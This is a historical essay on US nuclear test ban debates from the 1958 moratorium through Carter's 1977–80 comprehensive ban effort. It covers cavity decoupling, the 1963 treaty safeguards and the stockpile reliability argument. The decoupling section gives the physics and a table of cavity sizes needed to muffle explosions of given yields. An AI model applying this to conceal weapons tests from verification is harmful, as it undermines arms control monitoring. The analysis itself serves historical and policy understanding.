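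On 10 December 1958 Teller told Strauss that tests of up to 20 kilotons could go undetected and that the American delegation at Geneva had disregarded his memorandum on the subject. He wanted to say so publicly and was prepared to resign as Livermore's director. Strauss suggested a letter to Eisenhower instead. Teller feared that the White House staff would pass it to Killian and that the president would see only a short, disparaging version, so Strauss advised him to send it through Goodpaster.

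The new figures directly affected American policy. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests that produced a signal of seismic magnitude 4.75 or more. The AEC equated this with a yield of 19 kilotons. Soviet negotiators, using the 1958 figures, equated it with about five kilotons, so the two governments disagreed about which tests the proposal would ban.

### Why a cavity hides an explosion

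A more serious difficulty had appeared in January 1959, when Albert Latter, the RAND physicist who had written the Life article with Teller, announced that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. He calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. Ogle writes that Teller had apparently suggested the idea.

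In an ordinary underground test, engineers pack the device tightly into the rock, or "tamp" it. The explosion vaporises, melts and crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which generates strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads through the whole space before it presses on the walls. If the pressure is low enough, the walls move outward very slightly and spring back without breaking.

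The average pressure in the cavity is p = (γ − 1)W/V. Here W is the energy of the explosion, V is the volume of the cavity, and γ is a property of the hot gas, about 1.2 for air at these temperatures. If the rock stays elastic, a spherical cavity swells by 3pV/4μ, where μ is the stiffness of the rock. Combining the two expressions gives:

swelling = 3(γ − 1)W/4μ

The result no longer depends on the cavity's volume, so enlarging the cavity helps only until the walls stop breaking.

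Latter's figure meant that a 100-kiloton explosion might look like one of a third of a kiloton. Isegoria's *Decoupling is not a worry for anything but a very small explosion* (2019), a blog post quoting a longer article, reports Latter's claim that the Geneva network would miss an explosion that big.

The AEC first tested the theory with chemical explosives. In Project Cowboy, between December 1959 and March 1960, its scientists fired 1,000 pounds of explosive in the middle of a 30-foot cavity in salt and compared the signal with that of an equal charge packed tightly into the salt. The results approximately matched the theory. American experts still disagreed about whether the results confirmed the theory for nuclear explosions, which release their energy in a much hotter and more concentrated form.

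A check using a nuclear explosion would have broken the moratorium. The AEC planned a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity, and the administration looked for a way to convince the Soviet Union that such experiments were not weapons tests. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that, by July 1960, officials had proposed using outdated devices that Soviet scientists could examine. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy indicated its support on a Friday but withdrew it by Monday because members of both parties feared voters would think the Russians were getting something for nothing.

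The nuclear experiment had to wait until after the 1963 treaty. On 22 October 1964 the AEC exploded a 5.3-kiloton device, Salmon, 2,710 feet down in a Mississippi salt dome, according to the Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site* (2022). The explosion left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. On 3 December 1966 the AEC exploded a second device, Sterling, inside it. *Sterling revisited*, a re-examination of the seismic records, gives Sterling's yield as 0.38 kilotons.

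After allowing for the difference in yield, seismologists found that the cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. Sterling's 380 tons shook the ground like a tamped explosion of about five tons. Latter's prediction was roughly four times too high. Later calculations came closer to the measurements, but only once scientists allowed for pressure waves bouncing between the walls and assumed that the salt near the cavity had lost half its strength by flowing as the stress from the overlying ground relaxed. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* examines a pair of Soviet explosions, in 1971 and 1976, nearly a kilometre down in a salt dome at Azgir.

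Sterling's dimensions show how large a cavity a bigger hidden test would need. To conceal five kilotons, about 13 times Sterling's yield, at a similar depth in salt and with the same pressure, a country would need a cavity with 13 times the volume, or about 270,000 cubic metres. That is a sphere 80 metres across. If the cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of 70, the explosion would look like one of 0.07 kilotons. The other rows below use the same scaling. The last column gives the yield of the tamped explosion needed to create each cavity, judging by Salmon.

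| Hidden yield | Diameter of cavity | Apparent yield | Explosion needed to make the cavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 47 metres | 0.014 kilotons | 14 kilotons |
| 5 kilotons | 80 metres | 0.07 kilotons | 70 kilotons |
| 20 kilotons | 127 metres | 0.3 kilotons | 280 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 218 metres | 1.4 kilotons | 1,400 kilotons |

### Was decoupling an obstruction?

Critics have long suspected that the weapons scientists raised decoupling to prevent a treaty. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist whom Isegoria quotes, says the theory became a rallying point for people who wanted to keep testing. Ogle, who had spent his career conducting tests, shared the critics' suspicion and writes that the theory confused the guidance for American negotiators, "as probably intended". Teller's letter of August 1958 also shows that, before he had either the Hardtack II data or Latter's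 theory, he wanted small underground tests to remain legal.

But the physics was sound. Eisenhower's science advisers, including Bethe, who favoured a ban, accepted the theory within weeks. Chemical explosions supported it in 1960, and a nuclear explosion confirmed the effect in 1966. With seismic signals reduced by the measured factor of 70, a network that could not detect explosions below 20 kilotons would have missed any explosion for which a country could plausibly build a cavity. Negotiators would have been careless to ignore this, whatever Teller's motives were.

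Livermore also resisted rushing out convenient results. In May 1959, when officials wanted data for the next round of talks, Harold Brown, one of its physicists, told Starbird that it was better to take a year and be right. Ogle observed that both sides wanted the experiments. Supporters of testing hoped to prove that a determined cheat could defeat any detection network, while supporters of a treaty wanted to be sure that it would not put the United States at a disadvantage.

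Hiding a test in a salt cavity was possible, but the obstruction case was weak on whether it was practical. A country that used a nuclear explosion to create the cavity would first have to set off one about 14 times larger than the test it meant to hide. Dissolving the salt is quieter, but it takes about six cubic metres of fresh water for each cubic metre of salt, and the country must also dispose of the brine. Either way, the cavity must not collapse or leak radioactive gas.

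The evader also has to know the yield in advance, since a larger explosion than planned could break the walls and produce a much stronger signal. Los Alamos made a similar point in 1959 when it objected to combining weapons tests with seismic experiments, arguing that a weapons test might by definition not give the predicted yield. Developing a new weapon would require several tests, each carrying this risk.

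A scientific panel concluded in 1959 that a country could also evade a ban by testing in space. Such tests would be expensive. That September, Teller estimated that the United States would need about 18 months and $50 million to develop the ability to test in deep space, and $10 million to $15 million for each later explosion.

Better instruments have since narrowed the problem from explosions of tens of kilotons to very small ones. The chemical explosion that NNSA set off in Nevada on 30 September 2026 was meant especially to improve the detection of decoupled tests. Researchers fired it in a tunnel with radioactive tracers and recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping gas. Recording all of these helps because a cavity muffles the shaking but does not necessarily hide the other signals. NNSA linked the experiment to a decoupled test that the United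 States accuses China of conducting in June 2020. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the Chinese testing as alleged.

### The laboratories during the moratorium

On 22 August 1958, the day he offered to suspend testing, Eisenhower wrote to the three laboratory directors that weapons development must continue "with no less urgency than in the past". He also instructed the AEC to keep the laboratories vital. Its commissioners decided that savings in other programmes would go first to weapons, and they took no action on a proposal to limit each laboratory to 3,000 people. These assurances resembled the guarantees of 1963, although nobody had demanded them as a condition of supporting the moratorium.

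The design laboratories viewed the halt very differently. In January 1958 Bradbury had told Starbird that a pause might be good for Los Alamos because it would force the laboratory to take stock, and that the thought of a moratorium was, in the proper context, "not too painful". On 28 October Starbird asked him for plans to continue testing after the deadline. In Ogle's account, Bradbury came close to rebellion and replied that it was time to stop for a while. His main worry was a long halt, and he warned the AEC that after a couple of years the role of Los Alamos would no longer be obvious.

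Livermore, which Ogle describes as still trying to prove itself, prepared for the halt by looking for work that could continue. Teller's plans included a nuclear-powered ramjet engine, controlled fusion, basic research, seismic detection and Plowshare. Plowshare was particularly useful because it could legally keep designers and test staff busy. McCone, the new AEC chairman, conceded that any competent weapons scientist could tell from the instruments whether a civil explosion was really a weapons test.

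Livermore's own reviews show that the laboratory had plenty of work during the moratorium but lacked tests. In July 1959 Teller reported to Starbird that the moratorium, which he called a handicap, was still the most important influence on the laboratory's programme. The moratorium and a heavy commitment to turning proven designs into usable warheads together held back Livermore's more advanced ideas. For its new work on radiation weapons, an early form of the neutron bomb, the laboratory wanted about 80 more people and said it would have to cancel or delay other important projects. Its plans assumed that small underground tests would resume around the start of 1960.

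In February 1960 Teller told the AEC that Livermore could not develop some very important weapons without nuclear tests, because they involved really new ideas. This was probably true, but the reviews do not describe a laboratory in decline. Livermore also gained a new line of research in detecting underground tests. It and RAND had thought about the subject more than anyone else, so the AEC gave Livermore most of its work in the area. By the end of 1959, Livermore and Sandia had moved much of their test effort from weapons to seismic experiments.

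The organisation that ran Pacific tests suffered most. Officials assumed that public fear of fallout would prevent any return to atmospheric testing. In August 1959 they abolished the scientific group that had run the technical side of overseas tests for more than ten years. The Army's force at Eniwetok, the Pacific test site, fell from 1,000 at the end of 1958 to 20 a year later.

Money for readiness in Nevada was also tight. The AEC had $4.5 million for testing in the 1960 financial year, and by January it had committed $2.6 million to two seismic experiments. Starbird nevertheless authorised $3.3 million to prepare Livermore's tunnels, and then $700,000 for Los Alamos. Bradbury doubted that such preparations were much use. He wanted his staff to work as if there would be no tests in 1960, and thought this might delay a resumption of testing by no more than ten days.

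### The Soviet resumption

The moratorium rested on declarations, and either side could withdraw its own. Eisenhower let the American commitment expire on 31 December 1959, promising only to give notice before resuming tests. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. France, an American ally, tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of 45 explosions in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, and one was the largest bomb ever exploded. The preparations must have taken months, during which Soviet diplomats were still negotiating at Geneva. Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, announced on 5 September that American tests would resume without fallout. He wrote to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that the decision had become "inevitable"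 as soon as the Soviet Union resumed (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

The United States resumed testing in Nevada within weeks, but did not test in the Pacific again until 25 April 1962. The laboratories took this delay as the lesson of the moratorium. John Foster, who directed Livermore from 1961 to 1965, later described the return to testing as technically agonising and very costly. In his 1985 foreword to Ogle's history, he quoted Kennedy's remark about the Soviet deception: "if they fool us twice, it is our fault." The Soviet Union had just proposed another moratorium, and Foster warned that ignoring the history might mean repeating it.

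The evidence for this lesson is mixed. Ogle thought abolishing the scientific group was possibly the most serious mistake of the moratorium, but he admitted that keeping Eniwetok open might not have made the Pacific tests any earlier or more informative. Political hesitation also caused some of the delay, since Kennedy was still offering to ban atmospheric tests when he ordered underground ones.

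The Soviet action also differed from the cheating that Teller had warned about, which was hiding explosions in cavities. Foster himself writes in his foreword that neither country tested between early November 1958 and September 1961. The Soviet Union prepared in secret and then tested openly, on a scale that nobody could miss. Better seismometers would not have prevented this. The armed forces and laboratories concluded that the remedy was to pay for readiness throughout any future halt.

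### The 1963 hearings

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a stronger reason to reach an agreement. Negotiators in Moscow in July 1963 began with a comprehensive ban but again failed to agree on how to monitor underground tests. So they settled on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground testing, which Livermore had advocated since 1957.

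Livermore's leaders opposed the treaty anyway. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter report by the Federation of American Scientists, which had testified in favour, names Teller, Foster and Strauss as the main opposing witnesses. Bradbury, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg and defense secretary Robert McNamara supported the treaty.

Opponents said the United States needed more atmospheric tests for four technical reasons: to develop very large bombs like the Soviet ones, to check that missile silos would survive an attack, to build a defence against ballistic missiles, and to make sure that American warheads could penetrate a Soviet defence. Teller concentrated on missile defence. He thought there was a good chance that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 had produced a "decisive lead", and that Khrushchev was willing to sign because he now had the knowledge he needed.

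Teller also said the Soviet Union could install a missile defence, abandon the treaty in a day and carry out 100 or 500 explosions in the following week to see whether the defence worked. The United States would need three months to begin useful tests. If the Soviet results were bad, he said, the Soviet Union would have lost a treaty, and if they were good it would "have won the world".

McNamara and the scientists who supported him answered each technical claim. The United States had repeatedly chosen not to build enormous bombs, because several smaller ones destroyed more for the same resources. It dealt with uncertainty about silos by dispersing many missiles and designing them cautiously. Harold Brown, who had moved from Livermore to run research at the Pentagon, argued that the hardest parts of missile defence were telling warheads from decoys and handling many targets at once. More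 nuclear tests would help little with either problem, and the laboratories could develop the defensive warheads with underground tests. McNamara did concede that underground tests could not fully show how an incoming warhead would withstand blast.

George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, argued that waiting a few months to respond to a violation would make little difference, because a typical weapon took three to eight years to develop. Teller's scenario, however, required the Soviet Union to have a complete defence already in place, not just a new warhead. McNamara judged that any system it could soon deploy would probably be no better than one the United States had rejected as inadequate.

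Foster's objections were probably narrower than Teller's. In the Senate debate, reproduced in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator who supported the treaty said that every witness but Teller believed the United States had nuclear superiority, and remarked that "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller." The senator also said that all the other witnesses thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks, but this was an overstatement, since Foster and Strauss had also opposed the treaty.

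Of the four men who had directed Livermore by then, York and Brown, who had both left for posts in Washington, supported the treaty, while Teller and Foster, who still worked for the University of California, opposed it. This split could mean that a person's position shaped his advice, or that people who advised on the whole of defence saw that warheads were only a small part of the problem. The first explanation is harder to reconcile with Bradbury's support for the treaty, because he ran a laboratory that competed for the same tests and money. He had thought since at least 1958 that further refinement of weapons might not be worth its cost.

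### The four safeguards

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had more influence on doubtful senators than either laboratory director. They found that the treaty had military disadvantages but was acceptable on certain conditions. They feared "euphoria", a loss of vigilance towards the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reproduces the four measures they asked for, which became known as safeguards. These were promises about what the United States would do itself, and the Soviet Union had no part in them:

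- **Safeguard A:** "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons.
- **Safeguard B:** modern laboratories, with research programmes that would attract and keep scientists.
- **Safeguard C:** the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
- **Safeguard D:** better means of monitoring the treaty and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

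Safeguard C addressed the fear of another sudden resumption of testing like that of 1961, and Safeguard D the fear of hidden tests. Both fears dated from the previous five years. Safeguards A and B went further by making promises to the laboratories. Under Safeguard A, they would continue testing, which was their main activity, and under Safeguard B they would remain good places to work even if testing declined.

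Senators wanted Kennedy to promise to carry out the measures. Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the majority and minority leaders, went to see him, and on 10 September he sent them a letter giving the Senate "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", beginning with underground testing. The letter did much to win Dirksen's support, and other Republicans followed. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

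This was the first time an American president had exchanged guarantees to the weapons laboratories for support for a test ban. The laboratories received much of the benefit, but the support came from the Joint Chiefs and undecided senators, because the safeguards let them support arms control without appearing to weaken the country. Bradbury backed the treaty, and there is no sign that the safeguards changed Teller's or Foster's mind.

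According to the Federation of American Scientists, the discussion of safeguards became so intense that several witnesses said the treaty might speed up the arms race. Most of the technical witnesses thought it need not do so, and suggested that the treaty did not in itself require a large increase in testing. The administration nevertheless told senators that it would expand underground testing beyond its plan for the 1964 financial year.

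Testing continued at about one explosion a week until 1970, and about two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. These later tests proved more useful than the treaty's opponents had expected. Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, said in 1971 that without the tests since 1963 the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. Livermore designed the warheads for both missiles. A critic in The New York Review of Books looked at the same achievements and called the treaty a "bonanza for the military and its industrial allies".

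Safeguard B specified no sum, number of staff or date, so nobody could say exactly when a government had broken it. In practice, the steady underground programme sustained the design laboratories and kept their test staff employed. Safeguard C brought more work. Sandia converted three Air Force jets into flying laboratories, and scientists from all three weapons laboratories used them to rehearse atmospheric tests. Between rehearsals, they studied solar eclipses and cosmic rays from the aircraft.

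A president's letter could not bind his successors, and this second programme did not last. By the mid-1970s underground testing had made a return to atmospheric testing seem unnecessary and unlikely. The government cut funding for the aircraft, and in January 1976 President Ford rewrote Safeguard C to require only a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric testing, dropping the promise to do so promptly. Safeguard A lasted longer because the laboratories and the armed forces both used the underground tests every year. It was also the one promise that no president could repeat under a comprehensive ban, so President Clinton had to offer something else in his six safeguards of 1995.

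## Carter's test ban and the reliability argument, 1977–1980

The next treaty after 1963 left most of the laboratories' testing unrestricted. In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010), a commentary on declassified documents, says that Soviet officials had tried to interest Nixon in a comprehensive ban, but he wanted something to sign at a summit and settled for a hastily negotiated limit. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* passed on Nixon's order to finish all essential tests above 100 kilotons by January 1976, and Livermore did four years of normal development in two to complete several large warheads in time. Smaller tests continued. A secret government review, the Office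 of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*, counted more than 480 American underground weapons tests since 1963, about 300 of them under 10 kilotons.

Jimmy Carter wanted to end all nuclear testing, and five days after he took office in January 1977 his administration ordered a review of how to do it. His main purpose was to discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, as India had begun to do with a test in 1974. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought a comprehensive ban was a "nonstarter". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that the Chiefs told Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, in March 1977 that a ban was not in the country's interest.

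The review found that verification was still a problem, but called the reliability of the stockpile "a very contentious issue". The officials involved agreed that weapons already built would lose little reliability in the first five years without tests and might lose more over 10 to 20 years. Many weapon designers expected an almost complete loss of confidence after 20 years. Other experts thought this too gloomy, because the government had never made a thorough effort to prepare designs, factories and procedures for an end to testing.

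### What the directors told the Senate

Harold Agnew, director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, director of Livermore, testified about the 1974 treaty on 8 September 1977, but Senator Claiborne Pell, who chaired the hearing, also asked what would happen if all tests stopped. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977) contains their testimony and the letters on a comprehensive ban that both directors had written to Representative Jack Kemp in April.

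They argued first that warheads age. A warhead holds chemically reactive materials close together for years, and Agnew said a complete weapon had a planned life of about 20 years. Pell asked whether building no new weapons for 20 years would put the genie back in the bottle. Agnew said it would not, because the old weapons could be rebuilt, and he compared them to a car left on jacks until its tyres perished. When Pell pointed out that plutonium decays very slowly, Batzel agreed that its half-life was 24,000 years but said corrosion would damage a weapon long before then.

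Rebuilding was the difficult step. Batzel told Kemp that a manufacturer could in theory make a worn-out weapon again exactly as before, but that in practice something always changed, because an old material was no longer available, safety rules had become stricter or a small modification would save money. Somebody then had to judge whether the change would affect the explosion, and Batzel thought scientists could do so confidently only while working on a continuing series of nuclear tests. Without tests, he believed, they would gradually become incompetent and eventually be unable to recognise their own incompetence.

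The reliability argument was therefore partly about people, which made it hard to rebut. An inspector can take a warhead apart and look for corrosion, but the laboratories' only comparable check on a designer's judgement was a nuclear test.

Agnew was more hopeful than Batzel about the existing weapons. He told Kemp that with ample money, no restrictions on materials and adequate non-nuclear testing, the United States could probably maintain its stockpile for at least ten years. He expected the ability to design new weapons to last only a few years. He also warned that experienced people might no longer be there to assess a fault when one appeared, and that some past repairs had required nuclear tests.

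Pell pressed both men on how much of their laboratories' work would disappear. Agnew said that weapons took up less than half of the effort at Los Alamos, and that between a fifth and a third of that work was directly connected with tests. That comes to about 10% to 17% of the laboratory's effort. He then corrected himself and said that the need to inspect the stockpile more closely might offset even this reduction. Batzel said that maintaining the stockpile without tests would take between 60% and 80% of Livermore's existing effort.

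These answers count against the simplest institutional explanation, that the directors were defending jobs. They expected most of the jobs to survive and doubted that good designers would want them. But a director who told senators that a test ban would require nearly as much money as before was also protecting the laboratory's interests, and the sums were large. The administration expected to spend about $620 million on nuclear weapons research, testing and related facilities in fiscal year 1977, including $221 million on the tests.

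Agnew also objected on political grounds, saying he would not support further limits on testing until the Soviet Union had agreed to meaningful cuts in its missiles and its conventional forces in Europe. He did not oppose arms control in general. He had flown on the Hiroshima mission, and he told the senators that making the world's leaders watch a multi-megaton explosion in the air every five years would speed agreement.

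### From verification to reliability

The directors still had doubts about verification. Batzel thought existing instruments could identify an ordinary Soviet test in hard rock down to a few kilotons, and that American-designed stations on Soviet soil could lower the limit to one or two. Deliberate concealment could hide much larger explosions. Agnew conceded to Kemp that secret tests below five or ten kilotons had relatively little military importance in themselves, but he feared they would keep Soviet designers in practice while American designers lost their skills. His version of the old objection about cheating therefore depended on the newer one about reliability.

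Negotiators from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in Geneva in July 1977. The Soviet delegation wanted to exempt civil nuclear explosions from the ban, but in November Brezhnev offered to suspend them for three years. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator, reported to Carter in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)* that the Soviet side had substantially revised its position. According to Burr, the Americans also persuaded the Soviet side that the treaty should continue indefinitely.

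Carter was prepared to compromise on inspection too. In December, Brzezinski recommended in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that the United States insist on a few compulsory inspections each year, and most of Carter's senior advisers agreed. Warnke and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, preferred a right to challenge suspicious events, with the other side free to refuse a challenge if it gave an explanation. Carter wrote on the memorandum that he agreed with Warnke and Vance.

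As agreement on verification came closer, opponents of the treaty shifted their argument to the reliability of the stockpile. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* lists this shift among the reasons the administration hesitated, along with doubts among scientists, vigorous lobbying and fears that the Senate would not ratify a treaty. In November 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for urgent decisions, before serious negotiations resumed, on small nuclear experiments that might preserve confidence in the weapons and expertise at the laboratories.

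### The retreat from an indefinite treaty

Harold Brown had directed Livermore before John Foster and had testified for the 1963 treaty. Early in 1978 he made the fullest statement of the reliability argument inside the government. In *Memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown to the President’s Assistant*, he told Brzezinski that without any nuclear tests, confidence in the stockpile would be high at first and then decline at an accelerating rate. He knew of no way to ensure high reliability without some testing, but he acknowledged that nobody knew how to measure the decline.

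Brown suggested several ways to allow some tests under a treaty that would still be called comprehensive. The nuclear powers might keep the right to conduct small experiments or two to five larger tests a year. They might also phase testing out over, say, ten years or 25 tests, while designers adapted the stockpile to "wooden" warheads that their successors could replace with little testing or design help. He thought a combination might work best, such as five tests a year of up to 15 kilotons for five years, followed by experiments below one kiloton. Any such exception would have made it harder to persuade countries without nuclear weapons to give up testing altogether.

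James Callaghan, the British prime minister, told Carter by telephone in April that his own experts also wanted a few explosions during the treaty to check existing weapons, and that he would need a lot of convincing. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Carter replied that tests during the treaty would "short-circuit" its basic purpose, although some might be necessary after it expired. He added that nobody had yet brought him the question.

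The British government then proposed a treaty of fixed length. David Owen, the foreign secretary, was worried about maintaining the British stockpile, and five years was probably too short for much deterioration. Carter's senior advisers discussed the proposal on 2 May. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* shows how far the laboratories' concerns had spread by then:

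- The Joint Chiefs and DOE wanted permission for explosions of three to five kilotons, which they said would be adequate for solving reliability problems. Donald Kerr, who represented DOE, succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos the following year.
- The Department of Defense and DOE wanted the United States to announce a plan to resume testing when the treaty ended, and not merely keep the option. Brown said that this would make it easier to keep laboratory staff and would be more acceptable in Congress.
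- Everyone agreed that even explosions equivalent to a few pounds or tons of TNT would be useful for maintaining the laboratories.

A plan to resume testing would have required supporters of the ban to show why it should continue. With only an option to resume, opponents would have had to show why testing should restart. The State Department feared that announcing a plan to resume testing would weaken the treaty's effect on other countries.

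General David Jones, representing the Joint Chiefs, was the only participant who would not support even a fixed-term treaty. He cited poor verification and the laboratory directors' opinion that they could not maintain adequate confidence in the stockpile without tests. He admitted that the directors had been asked about an indefinite treaty, so Brzezinski's staff put further questions to Agnew and Batzel, who replied on 5 May.

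On 20 May, *Comprehensive Test Ban* (Brzezinski, 1978) set out Carter's decision to seek a five-year ban. Carter also refused the request for tests in the kiloton range. The laboratory directors, the Joint Chiefs and James Schlesinger, the secretary of energy, complained that they had been left out of the decision on the ban's length, although the directors had answered written questions two weeks earlier.

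Schlesinger reopened the matter on 12 June. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, he argued that if Carter would not allow kiloton tests, the laboratories' ability to keep their skills depended on whether the treaty lasted three years or five. After another meeting on 27 June, Brzezinski reduced the term to three years in *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, and Carter wrote "ok" on the draft. The treaty would end automatically, and Carter would tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing afterwards unless further studies and a vigorous safeguards programme showed this was unnecessary.

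| Date | Length of treaty the United States sought | Nuclear explosions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1977 | Indefinite | Undecided |
| 20 May 1978 | Five years | None in the kiloton range; smaller experiments under study |
| After 27 June 1978 | Three years | Experiments below 100 pounds |

Carter compromised on the treaty's duration and on the announcement, but very little on the size of the explosions. A three-kiloton explosion releases about 60,000 times as much energy as 100 pounds of TNT.

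The directive gave stockpile safety and reliability as the reason for a three-year term, but the advice Carter's officials had received does not really support this. The 1977 review had found that reliability would decline only slightly in five years, and Agnew had told Kemp that the stockpile could last at least ten. The stronger reason for preferring three years was to protect weapons design capability. In July Schlesinger forwarded the directors' comments in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President’s Assistant* and wrote that a shorter treaty was clearly better for "delaying the loss of weapons design capability". He expected any harm to safety and reliability to be limited.

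The administration had shortened the treaty to three years largely so that weapon designers would stay and wait for it to end, but the laboratories were still not satisfied. Schlesinger warned that it would be hard to keep key designers motivated, and asked for tangible assurances that the country would resume testing and have enough money to do so. He also saw a small chance that an important weapon would develop a fault while the treaty prevented tests of boosted primaries.

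### Vance's alternative

Vance tried to stop the retreat in a letter to Carter written around 12 June, which Burr summarises. He questioned whether reliability required experiments equivalent to hundreds of pounds or tons of TNT. The United States would not want countries without nuclear weapons to conduct experiments that large, so he recommended a limit of a few pounds or a little more. He wanted a strong safeguards programme, built on computer simulation and tighter quality control, to take the place of larger experiments.

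The two parts of his proposal addressed different steps in Batzel's argument. Better quality assurance would help find defects and keep rebuilt parts close to the originals. Simulation would help designers judge whether a remaining difference mattered, using calculations they could compare with earlier test results.

Vance's idea had some support in government planning. The 1977 review found that the United States led the Soviet Union in the computers and programs needed to simulate weapons. That year officials told Pell that under a ban they would move test staff to simulation, calculation, non-nuclear experiments and other weapons research, at least for the first three to five years. But they thought that such safeguards could only delay the stockpile's decline and that the laboratories would be very unlikely to develop new warheads.

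Stockpile Stewardship later took the same approach on a much larger scale. In 1978, however, Vance named no budget or new machines, and the laboratory directors had not said that simulation could replace tests, so he could not offer what made the later bargain possible. The June directive adopted a safeguards programme, but the programme was meant to help decide whether to resume testing after three years. Much of the evidence for that decision would have had to come from the laboratories, whose directors already thought tests were necessary.

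### The dissenting weapons scientists

Three veterans of nuclear weapons design, Norris Bradbury, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin, disagreed with the directors and wrote to Carter in August 1978 that the government could keep existing weapons in working order without nuclear tests. Bradbury had run Los Alamos for 25 years, and Mark had led its theoretical division for most of that time. Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had designed the device for the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test in 1952.

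They argued that confidence in the stockpile had always rested almost entirely on non-nuclear work. Technicians took weapons apart, inspected and tested the components, and replaced defective ones. The laboratories had very rarely taken a weapon from the stockpile and exploded it to see whether it still worked. Under a test ban, manufacturers could remake worn parts to the original specifications.

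This answered Batzel's main point, that somebody always made changes when rebuilding a weapon. The three dissenters thought the government could refuse most of those changes if it was willing to give up improvements and some savings. Their argument was about the existing stockpile, and they did not claim that the laboratories could design reliable new weapons without tests. Brown's memorandum raised the harder objection that some old materials or processes might be impossible to reproduce or no longer legal. Missiles would also change, and old warheads might not fit the new ones.

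Secret documents supported the dissenters' account of past practice. According to the 1977 review, testing weapons for confidence had not generally been necessary because new types replaced old ones relatively quickly. In late 1980, Brzezinski and Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, told the president in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that the laboratories had not previously conducted confidence tests of production-line warheads.

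Batzel could reply from the same history that if the armed forces had usually retired weapons before they aged, a record of few problems was little evidence of how a 30-year-old warhead would behave. He told Kemp that several faults had required nuclear tests held solely to fix them, and that there would have been many more faults if weapons had stayed in service longer. The details were secret, and their release led to a dispute over the numbers in the 1980s.

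The three dissenters no longer ran a weapons laboratory, had no test programme to protect and would not have had to answer for a failed weapon. In 1963 Livermore's past and present directors had divided over the treaty according to where they worked, but by 1978 Brown no longer fitted that pattern. He had left the laboratory 17 years earlier and still thought high reliability required some tests, so a director's job alone cannot explain the belief.

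The Federation of American Scientists gave a more radical answer in a June 1978 editorial, which imagined a future in which nuclear weapons seemed irrelevant and governments let their warheads become obsolete out of "sheer disinterest". On this view, a slow loss of reliability need not be a disaster. The 1977 review had made a related point about stability, since a country that doubted its weapons would be less confident in a disarming first strike. But it would also be less confident in its ability to retaliate, and a president who needed 67 votes in the Senate could hardly present an unreliable deterrent as an advantage.

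### Why there was no treaty

After retiring from Los Alamos, Agnew told an interviewer that he and Batzel had turned Carter around, and that Carter had therefore not introduced the treaty. The documents support a smaller claim, that the directors helped to persuade Carter to change the treaty's terms. Carter's advisers had the directors' opinion on 2 May, and by 20 May he had dropped the plan for an indefinite treaty. He kept trying to get a treaty on other terms.

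In September 1978, after the directors had given this advice, Carter told Brzezinski that he was inclined to go ahead with a three-year ban. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a meeting in the second half of that year, Carter asked Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, to move rapidly to a complete test ban. Just before signing SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, Carter handed Brezhnev a letter that called for a comprehensive test ban "with or without Britain", as quoted in a note to another Office of the Historian *Memorandum of Conversation*, from June 1979.

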